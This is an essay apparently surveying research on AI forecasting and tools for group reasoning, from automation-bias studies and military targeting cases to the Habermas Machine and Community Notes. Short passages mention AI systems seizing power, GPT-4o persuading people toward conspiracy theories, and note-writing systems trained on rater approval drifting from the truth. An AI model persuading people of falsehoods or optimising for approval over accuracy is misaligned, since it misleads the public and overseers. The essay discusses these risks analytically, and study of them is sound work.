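The negative number in the table comes from a different kind of question, in which Merrill and colleagues asked each model for a range of values, such as how much money a civilisation in the game would have many turns later. The model gave five points on the range, including one that it gave the outcome only a 10% chance of exceeding. The scoring rule in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it heavily penalises a wildly high estimate. More capable models tended to do better at the shortest horizon, with a correlation of 0.67, but worse at the longest, where the correlation was −0.42.

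The stronger models detected accelerating growth and raised the top of their range to match. When a war or a collapse ended the growth, that top estimate was far too high. Suppose an epidemic has reached 1,000 cases a day and later falls to 500. Two models that had both given a 70% chance of more than 1,000 cases would receive the same Brier score, even if one put the top of its range at 5,000 and the other at 500,000.

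To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grow exponentially until a public-health measure stops them. The correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance was −0.62. It was +0.61 for series that grew linearly before a similar crash. They also found negative correlations in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis and hyperinflation, but they had picked those cases because the trend broke. Their fairest test used data on measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962 and included every suitable season in every state, 1,339 in all. More capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (0.64) and worse at forecasting twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

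Knowledge of the subject did not reliably help. Models recognised the hyperinflations in 46 of 48 checks, but telling them what the numbers were did not improve the correlation. Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Ordinary progress seems to make these errors worse, so a method that fixed them would clearly lift a forecaster above the default line. The errors also concern epidemics and economic collapses, which are close to the long-tail events that the 2021 agenda was concerned with. But an overestimate is not always worse than an underestimate. In the measles data, the stronger models' high estimates came closer to the real peaks of bad seasons but lost points in the many mild ones. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep ready might prefer the high estimates.

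### The order in which tools arrive

Even a forecaster that only keeps pace with general progress might be worth building early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work on existential risk when they write of improving safety "differentially". Bostrom's principle of differential technology development is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first. If ordinary progress in biology will eventually produce both an engineered virus and its vaccine, the number of deaths still depends on which arrives first.

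The 2022 rule compares how safe systems are at a given level of ability, while Bostrom's principle concerns when technologies arrive. Suppose ordinary progress would give propagandists highly persuasive AI in 2029 and foreign ministries a reliable forecaster in 2030. If researchers bring the forecaster forward to 2028, they build something that would have existed by 2030 anyway, but officials have it when the persuasive AI arrives.

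Ren and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a high correlation. They suggest that if stronger models will have a safety property anyway, researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist. Which side is right about forecasting depends on how much time the extra work gains and whether it also makes the danger arrive sooner.

The gain from work on accuracy looks small if ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind specialised forecasters, as Alexander estimated. A ministry may well need more than six months to approve a new tool and train its staff, so work on adoption could bring the benefit forward by more than work on accuracy. Work on adoption also carries less risk of speeding up AI in general.

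### Training models and applying them

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this kind of division for other problems. When researchers say they must advance capabilities to study a long-term danger, the two reply that the rest of the field will make those advances and safety researchers can use the results. Likewise, the 2022 post advises machine ethics researchers to use models' existing knowledge of the world rather than build better predictors.

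Forecasting leaves some room for such work. Even in the Metaculus tournament of early 2025, when the underlying model mattered most, Wilson and Bash found that one entry stood out for what its developer had built around the model. Twsummerbot used GPT-4o, already an old model, and came 8th out of 45 with an average score of 5.5. Metaculus's own simple bot used the same model and came 44th, with an average of −5.5. Both bots had the same general ability, so the entire gap lies above the default line, like the gains in the anomaly-detection example. By autumn 2025 such gaps had become common among the best bots.

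Holding the model fixed would therefore be a fair way to credit forecasting research, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last. They argue that once a score becomes popular, there is strong pressure to raise it in the easiest way, which is to use a stronger model. Nearly all tournament developers had done so by late 2025. The software also has uses outside forecasting. For example, Twsummerbot let its model decide which tools to call, and that technique works just as well for an agent that books flights or writes code.

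The safest projects under the 2022 rule leave the forecasting model as it is and change how people use it. A developer could turn a minister's vague worry into questions that an existing model can answer, or show which assumption a forecast depends on. Most boxes on the x-risk sheet would be left unticked, though a tool that searches the web would require a tick at question 12. Such projects would not improve scores on a benchmark of forecasting accuracy, which makes them harder to publish as machine learning research.

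### Aggressors and traders

A project can help people with harmful aims even if it doesn't improve general capabilities. In cybersecurity, Hendrycks and Mazeika could ask researchers to build threat detectors and not automated break-in tools. Forecasting research can't be separated into defensive and offensive work in this way. An estimate of whether a country's allies would defend it is as useful to a government planning an invasion as to one trying to prevent it.

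The effect of a forecast depends heavily on who sees it. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. If both believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war, and no division of the territory gives both sides that much. If both accept a forecast of 50%, each expects only 35, and both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 35. A shared forecast can therefore remove a reason to fight, while a private one can help an aggressor choose when to attack. This gives researchers who want to reduce the risk of war a reason to publish forecasts, although publication also informs terrorists and other groups that nobody can bargain with.

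Traders are usually less of a worry, because their profits from better forecasts come mostly from other traders' losses, and their trades make market prices more informative for everyone else. The danger is greatest when traders can cause the event they bet on, for example by sabotaging the grid after betting on a power cut.

The case for spending safety money on accuracy is also weaker because accurate forecasts can earn trading profits. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect problems to be neglected when markets give people little reason to solve them. Investment firms such as Bridgewater already pay for better forecasters, but they have much less reason to pay for a tool that warns a minister about a danger nobody has asked about.

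## Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Better forecasts sometimes lead to better decisions, but hardly anyone has measured how often. The 2021 agenda assumed that they do. In experiments, AI advice has made people's forecasts more accurate, but the evidence that governments then make better decisions is mostly anecdotes and cases whose details are confidential.

For a forecast to improve a decision, five things have to go right. Somebody has to ask the right question, and the answer has to arrive while the choice is still open. The decision-maker has to believe the forecast, and it has to differ enough from what they already thought to change the best choice. Finally, officials have to carry out the new choice. If each of these happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of forecasts would make a difference (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Greater accuracy helps a forecaster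 win trust and makes the forecast more likely to point to the right choice, but it doesn't help when an official asks the wrong question or gets the answer too late.

### When a more accurate probability matters

Suppose a foreign ministry is deciding whether to evacuate an embassy before a possible attack. Evacuation costs 20, counting both money and lost influence. If the staff are still there when an attack comes, the loss is 100. If p is the probability of an attack, the ministry should evacuate when p × 100 > 20, which means when p is above 20%. More generally, a precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking when p is greater than its cost divided by the loss.

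The table shows four cases in which the ministry replaces a poor forecast with one that gives the true chance of an attack.

| Old forecast | Better forecast | Best choice | Improvement in expected Brier score | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | Evacuate either way | 0.09 | 0 |
| 15% | 25% | Changes to evacuating | 0.01 | 5 |
| 25% | 15% | Changes to staying | 0.01 | 5 |
| 2% | 12% | Stay either way | 0.01 | 0 |

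In the second row, staying has an expected cost of 25 and evacuating costs 20, so the better forecast saves 5. The first row has by far the largest gain in accuracy, but it saves the ministry nothing because it doesn't change the decision. On a forecasting benchmark, that gain would still be scored nine times as high as the gain in the second row.

Taleb and colleagues asked whether refining the chance of a conflict from 15% to 17% would ever make a practical difference. If a decision depends on a threshold, the refinement matters only if the threshold lies between those figures, at 16% for example. Decisions made in steps have more thresholds. A ministry might send families home at 5%, non-essential staff at 15% and everyone else at 40%, so a change from 2% to 12% would lead it to send families home. Small improvements in forecasts are therefore most useful to organisations that have already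 worked out what they would do at each level of risk.

### Experiments with AI assistants

The main experiment on forecasting with a chatbot's help is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), the 991-person study mentioned earlier. Members of the public, recruited online in November 2023, forecast six numbers for the end of that year, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and how many commercial flights would operate on New Year's Eve. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker chatbot with instructions not to make forecasts.

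People with the good assistant had 24% lower average error than the control group, and those with the biased one had 28% lower average error. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant and depended heavily on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

Surprisingly, even the deliberately biased assistant helped its users. When the researchers asked it to forecast arrivals by sea, its answer was 471% too high, and its users did about as well on that question as the control group. Its forecast of commercial flights was 46% too high, yet its users were far more accurate than the control group. Many participants probably had little idea how many aircraft fly on an ordinary day, so a figure of roughly the right size was useful even if it was wrong. A minister's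 staff would usually know the rough size already and might gain less. But Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that weaker forecasters benefited more than stronger ones.

They also found no consistent sign that the assistant made people's forecasts too similar, which would have reduced the accuracy of the crowd average. But the experiment compared a strong chatbot with a weak one, so it doesn't measure the gain over forecasting without a chatbot, and participants didn't have to make any decisions.

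People seem willing to take advice from AI. In another forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and then gave a final answer. The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave the recommendation, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means copying it. The weight was 0.65 for a company's AI system, 0.55 for a personal AI assistant and 0.55 for a human expert. Someone whose first forecast was 100 and whose company's AI recommended 200 would end up at about 165. Participants gave AI and human advice similar weight, and the margins of error overlap widely, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust AI more than an expert. Their final forecasts were also more accurate on average than their first ones.

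### Relying on the machine too much

The agenda warned about over-reliance on an accurate forecaster. This is a form of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2026 study, gives a good picture of the problem.

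*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without an AI model's help on 122 questions where the model had low confidence and a human check should be most useful. When the model was right, its help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, its help made no significant difference. But people who saw the model's wrong answers adopted them more often than not, so they were poor at catching its mistakes.

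The way an assistant presents its work can affect how much people over-rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked whether sentences written by AI were factually correct. Some participants saw only search results and extracts from the evidence. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its stated confidence. Verdicts and confidence scores caused over-reliance, but evidence alone did not. The agenda's forecaster could cause the same problem, because a probability is both a verdict and a confidence score. A cautious designer could show officials the evidence first and reveal the machine's probability only after they had written down their own.

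People's knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on its advice, but the relationship is not linear. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of politicians, one introductory briefing on AI could make a minister more likely to over-rely on it.

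Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and a survey of about twelve minutes can't show how an officer would behave several days into a war.

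Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a system that is nearly always right get little practice at noticing when it's wrong. Progress in machine forecasting may therefore make over-reliance worse.

These experiments mostly concern questions with a definite answer, such as which country an aircraft belongs to. Over-reliance on a forecast is harder to detect, because a single outcome rarely shows whether the probability was wrong.

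Sometimes people would do better not to adjust a machine's forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a large field experiment on retail demand forecasts, in which the value of human adjustments depended on the uncertainty of the task and the forecast horizon. Fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short. A shop can work out when to let staff intervene because it soon learns whether it ordered too much. This is harder for a foreign ministry, which makes far fewer comparable decisions and may wait years for the results.

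### Forecasting inside governments

Governments have experimented with forecasting for more than a decade. In 2010 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, launched a tournament to find the best ways to collect and combine probability judgements. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), one team's part of the tournament involved more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions. The British government later set up an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar, and the research organisation RAND runs a forecasting initiative that advises the US government.

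Before modern chatbots existed, IARPA also ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether people could forecast geopolitical events better if they saw predictions from statistical models (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). SAGE, a system built for the competition, beat a group of people working without machine help. These programmes are good evidence that governments can obtain more accurate forecasts, but their scores don't show whether any president or minister made a different decision because of those forecasts.

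A former policy adviser at the British Treasury, who led its team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine, now runs the Swift Centre, an organisation that trains institutions in forecasting. The adviser wrote in an essay that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People who had built AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, reported the same problem. Once a tool was fairly reliable, its users wanted help choosing questions more than they wanted probabilities.

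Forecasts must also get past the minister's private office, where officials check each document first and tend to send back a raw percentage as too technical. The former adviser had worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. When the adviser asked dozens of officials about the large research reports that forecasting organisations publish, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. According to the essay, Britain has closed its internal forecasting market and a US intelligence agency has ended its own.

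Still, the former adviser thinks forecasting can help by exposing disagreements that people in ordinary policy meetings hide with words such as "likely" or "could". If two colleagues have to write down numbers and turn out to be 40 percentage points apart, they can find out why. Unlike the benefit the agenda expected, this one doesn't require a very accurate forecaster. The adviser would gain if donors moved money from research to training, but is describing how documents reach a minister from direct experience.

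### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

In 2026, a forecaster who had once been ranked first on Manifold argued that donors should stop funding forecasting, on which the forecaster estimated charitable spending at nearly $100 million. The forecaster said people had become attached to forecasting as a tool and then looked for problems it could solve, much as cryptocurrency enthusiasts had done. The forecaster added that forecasting is fun, and that correcting a market from 57% to 53% feels productive even if nobody will use the result.

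The critic's main point was that after so much spending on forecasting, forecasters should be able to name decisions that turned out better because of their work, just as charities can count the hens no longer in cages or the lives that malaria nets have saved. The critic could find very few such decisions. The critic accepted that donors should sometimes fund a project that will probably fail, but added that this policy only works if they stop funding the projects that do fail.

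The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute shared many of these concerns but was more optimistic, and thought the right comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data for anyone to use, such as Our World in Data. Their benefits are spread over many users and hard to trace. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities and has advised senior US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential.

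One public example comes from a tournament on existential risks, where the institute's forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. That result helped persuade Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. The funder believed the forecast and acted on it in time, but it already supported forecasting, and its decision was to pay for more measurement. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a general or a finance minister would respond.

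Forecasts that influence decisions may not improve them. One commenter replied that the AI companies' scaling policies were weak, and that companies ignored them when they got in the way of profit. The commenter also objected that superforecasters in the tournament had given human extinction from AI only about a 1% chance. If that figure is much too low, and companies relied on it, the institute's advice could have made their policies worse. The chief executive acknowledged that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that fitting conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs was still a major challenge.

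The critic is right that the public evidence is thin. Confidential successes may be real, but outsiders can't count them or any confidential failures. The comparison with public data is fair up to a point, but it also lowers the standard of proof, since think tanks rarely show that they improved a decision. A randomised trial that gave forecasts to half of a large group of officials or grant-makers and compared the choices of the two halves would be more convincing. A researcher who helps run a platform for predicting the results of social science studies knew of no such trial, but was working on one. The same researcher supports forecasting, but expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with it.

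The chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and to let officials add confidential documents and ask exactly the question they care about. Forecasts that cost a dollar or two each need to change very few decisions to pay for themselves. That answers much of the complaint about cost, and AI could also help with timing and badly chosen questions. Officials would still have to find time to read the forecasts and be willing to act on them.

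### Maven and the school in Minab

The agenda's tools were meant for command and control centres as well as political leaders, and the US military now uses AI in such centres on a large scale. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps using Maven before 2026 needed about twenty people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting unit of more than two thousand.

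The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with Maven's help. On the first day, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children.

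Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in an internal Pentagon review. The sources cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven. US databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

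A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the work said Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

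Maven, the targeting software, helped staff decide what to hit, whereas the agenda's tools would estimate what might happen next and help leaders identify questions they had missed. The strike therefore doesn't show that such tools would fail. It also doesn't show that AI made mistakes more common, because nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign planned without Maven. Crews also make fatal errors by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

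If the press reports are accurate, however, the case does show how information can fail to reach the people making a decision. An analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Somebody in the US government already had the relevant fact, so a better prediction was unnecessary. The pace of the attack left less time for extra checks, and the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90% over several years. At the command responsible for the Middle East, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from any of these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

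Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. Targeting systems don't address whether more strikes will win a war. The advisory tool described in the agenda might have prompted leaders to consider that question, but someone would first have had to want it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

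Another incident from 2026 is closer to the agenda's concerns, because it involved a chatbot and a risk of escalation between great powers. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. They called off the operation when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

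In the agenda, machine advice was meant to correct misperceptions in a crisis, but here it apparently created one. One near miss doesn't show how often chatbots mislead analysts, or how often they prevent errors that go unreported. But it does suggest that a machine adviser for a command centre should show the documents behind each claim, as the less directive assistants did in the fact-checking experiments, so that an officer can check the claim before acting on it.

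## Can AI help groups reason and notice what they have missed?

AI can help a group write a statement that most of its members accept, and it can quickly list things a decision-maker may have missed. There is far less evidence that groups using such tools end up with more accurate beliefs, because most tests have measured approval or agreement instead.

The adviser in the 2021 agenda was meant for leaders. Since about 2024, developers working under the name "AI for epistemics" have also built tools for groups and the public, such as machine mediators and fact-checkers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came closest to proposing such tools in its section on alignment. It suggested systems that simulate deliberation about competing values, but they were meant to help choose goals for machines.

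### Why an adviser is hard to score

Judging whether a consideration was crucial is harder than scoring an election forecast, because no later event settles the question. Suppose officials are planning to invade Cuba, and an adviser asks whether its defenders have nuclear warheads. If the officials cancel the invasion because of the question, nobody finds out what would have happened. If they investigate and find no warheads, the question may still have been a good one. Suppose there is a 5% chance of warheads, investigating means a loss of 1, and invading in ignorance of them means a loss of 100. Investigating prevents an expected loss of 5, but it finds nothing 19 times out of 20. A score based on what turned up would therefore count most good questions of this kind as false alarms.

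Without a complete list of the important considerations, researchers also can't measure an adviser's recall, meaning the share of those considerations that it raised. Leaders want an adviser mainly for its recall. If experts consider 8 of an adviser's 20 suggestions important, its precision is 40%, but its recall is 80% if there were 10 important considerations in total and 20% if there were 40.

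Researchers could estimate how many important considerations two advisers have missed by adapting a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one adviser raises 12 important considerations, the other raises 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 between them, so about four are missing. But the method assumes that the advisers miss things independently. Language models learn from much of the same text and probably share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low.

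### The Habermas Machine

Builders of tools for groups have mostly measured whether people like the result, which is easier to measure. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in October 2024. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

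Small groups in the United Kingdom used the system to discuss political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in five steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, using what that member wrote.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule to choose what to show the group.
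5. Members write criticisms, and the program uses them to produce a revised statement.

The voting rule compares drafts in pairs. If three members of a group of five rank a draft first, it beats every other draft, however much the other two members dislike it. The vote alone would let a bare majority decide what the group says, but the criticisms give the minority another chance to change the text. When Tessler and colleagues compared the texts mathematically, they found that successful statements included dissenting views while still reflecting the majority's position.

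The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together during the process. The team replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

These results are about agreement, which a mediator could produce by being vague, though the high ratings for clarity count against that. A more serious worry is that people can agree on something false, and the system does not check facts. If four members of a group believe a false statistic and the fifth knows the right one, a mediator that brings all five to the same view may leave none of them right. Researchers could test for this by giving groups factual questions with known answers and comparing members' accuracy before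 and after mediation. A question like the voting age is largely about values, so there may be no correct answer, and a statement that people on both sides accept is useful in itself.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, comes closer to testing beliefs because its notes make factual claims. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

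X publishes the method. The basic model predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the general average, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and i(n) is how helpful the note is to people of all viewpoints. In the last term, f(u) is the rater's position on a viewpoint scale that the program infers from past ratings, and f(n) is the note's position on the same scale. The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that makes it attribute ratings to the note's general quality only when shared viewpoint can't explain them. A note counts as helpful if i(n) is at least 0.40.

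Suppose μ + i(u) is 0.3 for everyone who rates two notes. Raters on one side, with f(u) = 1, all give the first note 1, and raters on the other side, with f(u) = −1, all give it 0. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit is i(n) = 0.2 and f(n) = 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. X doesn't show this note. Even if 90 of its 100 raters come from the side that rated it 1, so that its average rating is 0.9, i(n) is still 0.2. The second note has a lower average, 0.8, but it is the same on both sides, so i(n) = 0.5 and X shows the note.

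Agreement between opponents is a better sign of truth than popularity, because a claim can become popular just by flattering one side. But the rule still lets through falsehoods that both sides believe and blocks truths that one side refuses to accept. A 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* judged about 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, which suggests that the notes X shows are usually right, at least on that subject. The study can't show how many accurate notes the rule kept from readers.

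In 2025 X began letting developers submit AI systems that write notes, which people still rate. Longterm Wiki's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, an encyclopedia entry with machine-written summaries, credits a system by Nathan Young and Robert Gordon with the first AI-written note to win approval, and says the system's notes have been viewed more than 2.5 million times. It also says that early notes reduce shares of misleading posts by 25% to 50%, while late ones have almost no effect. AI's main advantage may therefore be speed. But fewer shares don't prove that readers changed their minds, since some may only have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

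Automation can also get more false notes past the rating rule. If a false note has a 2% chance of approval, a volunteer who writes one will probably fail, but a program that tries a hundred different false notes has an 87% chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. A developer who trains a system on past approvals also teaches it to write what raters accept, which may gradually diverge from what is true.

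### The case for "AI for epistemics"

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) is one of the fullest early justifications for the field. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for very advanced AI, published it. Finnveden expects AI to take over most of the work of finding things out and passing them on, so small differences in how people build and use it could have large effects.

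His link to safety is more direct than the one in the 2021 agenda. He thinks most of the risk that AI systems seize power comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who don't want this to happen but underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his estimate of it would more than halve. That is a personal judgement, and it assumes well-calibrated beliefs among the people who matter, which is far more than any single tool could achieve. The benefit also depends on the error being factual. A chief executive who understands the risk and accepts it to win a race would not change course.

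Finnveden argues that it is worth acting early because good and bad habits of reasoning both reinforce themselves. People with poor methods find it hard to recognise better ones. People may also be more willing to support a truth-finding method before they learn that it contradicts them, because they expect an honest method to agree with what they already believe. He is less certain of this argument than of the subject's importance.

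Finnveden also suggests what to measure. One of his goals is "asymmetric persuasion", meaning that AI should be much better at persuading people of true claims than false ones. Measuring this would distinguish better beliefs from mere agreement, because the researcher knows which claims are true. He also proposes testing whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to an AI about related topics.

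The results so far are mixed. Finnveden cites an evaluation in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. But in a later experiment, GPT-4o was as effective at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Whether a model strengthens or weakens false beliefs may depend mostly on what the person running it asks it to do.

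Finnveden recommends that technical projects avoid problems that more computing power will solve anyway or that companies already have strong reasons to work on. He favours experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to check. He writes more about technical work than about getting people to trust AI findings to the right degree, but he does not consider the technical work more important.

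### Prototypes and prizes

In 2025 the research-tool company Elicit and the funding platform Manifund held a hackathon. About forty people took part, and three of the nine judged projects shared $10,000. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit asked in an opening speech how anyone could tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just a pleasant interface to play with.

One winner was Squaretable, by David Nachman, which is close to the agenda's adviser. A language model suggests options, factors to consider and a weight for each factor, and fills in a table with a value for every option on every factor. Ordinary arithmetic then gives each option a score, which is the sum of its values multiplied by the weights. Consider a health minister who must choose whether to release an AI diagnosis system now or test it for six more months. The minister has thought of speed and cost, with equal weights:

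| Factor | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 4 |
| Cost | 7 | 5 |
| Patient safety (suggested by the tool) | 2 | 9 |

On speed and cost alone, releasing now scores higher than testing first, by 8 to 4.5. If the tool adds patient safety and gives it half the total weight, testing first scores higher, by 6.75 to 5. Patient safety is then a crucial consideration by definition, because it has changed the decision. If it gets only a fifth of the weight, releasing now still scores higher, by 6.8 to 5.4. The table makes it easy to see whether a consideration changes the answer, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give it. One of the hackathon's organisers noted that Nachman did not seem to think the model's suggestions were very good.

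Another winner was a tool that looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. The organisers praised Panda Smith and Charlie George for running it on about a hundred papers instead of showing only a few successes. When a reader later tried it on a paper dated December 2024, the tool gave a 90% retraction score because it treated the date as being in the future, although the paper's content had raised no serious concerns. Mistakes like this are easy to catch, but it would be harder to correct a tool that gave a plausible but wrong reason for dismissing a paper's argument.

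The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start projects and organisations, ran a larger effort, the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on tools for coordination and epistemics. According to Longterm Wiki, the fellowship had 30 fellows and more than 25 projects. If the number of fellows is right, the stipends totalled between $750,000 and $1.5 million.

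The wiki describes several projects that deal with the same measurement problem:

- **Deep Future** compresses a week-long scenario workshop into 10 to 15 minutes. Asked how AI agents would change the web by 2030, it listed 38 driving forces. The list might contain something a planner missed, but it doesn't show which of the 38 deserve attention.
- **Deliberation Markets** lets people submit arguments, which language models turn into a probability. In a live demonstration, one argument moved the probability from 32% to 65%. That is useful if the argument was sound, but a well-written false argument might do the same.
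- **Polis 2.0** had more than 1,000 Americans vote over 90,000 times on more than 1,000 statements about AI. It found broad agreement on deepfakes and privacy, and a partisan split on how to regulate. Each person voted on only about 9% of the statements, and the result describes opinion, not whether the opinions are well informed.
- **DeliberationBench** compares AI persuasion with Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it before giving their views.

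DeliberationBench offers a way to judge an AI's influence on people's opinions when a question has no correct answer. If the AI shifts opinions in the same direction as careful discussion does, it is probably doing something better than manipulating people. But the standard is only as good as the original poll. The organisers choose the briefing papers and experts, and participants can share a mistake.

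In 2026 FLF ran a competition for AI-assisted investigation with three test cases: the origins of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The COVID-19 case shows why clearer arguments could be valuable. In 2024 two people debated the virus's origins for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both expert judges decided that it had come from animals. Yet six analyses of the same evidence gave odds that ranged over 23 orders of magnitude. Such analyses multiply the weights of each piece of evidence, so two analysts who differed by a factor of ten on each of 23 pieces would end up that far apart. A tool that laid out the steps would let them find where they disagree most.

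The winners shared more than $200,000. FLF's judges asked whether an entry would help someone reason better, whether it would work on other topics, and whether later investigators could build on it. This is probably the best available method, but it relies on whether the reasoning looked better to the judges, who sometimes disagreed.

In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, Lewis (2026) describes his winning entry. His website, HowTruthful, shows a statement with a five-point rating of its truth and a list of arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page with its own arguments, so a reader can keep going until the claims are simple enough to judge. For the contest, Lewis added AI instructions that break essays and videos into separate statements and link each one to its source. The AI has to make every statement clear on its own, for example by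 changing "It looks blue" to "The sky looks blue".

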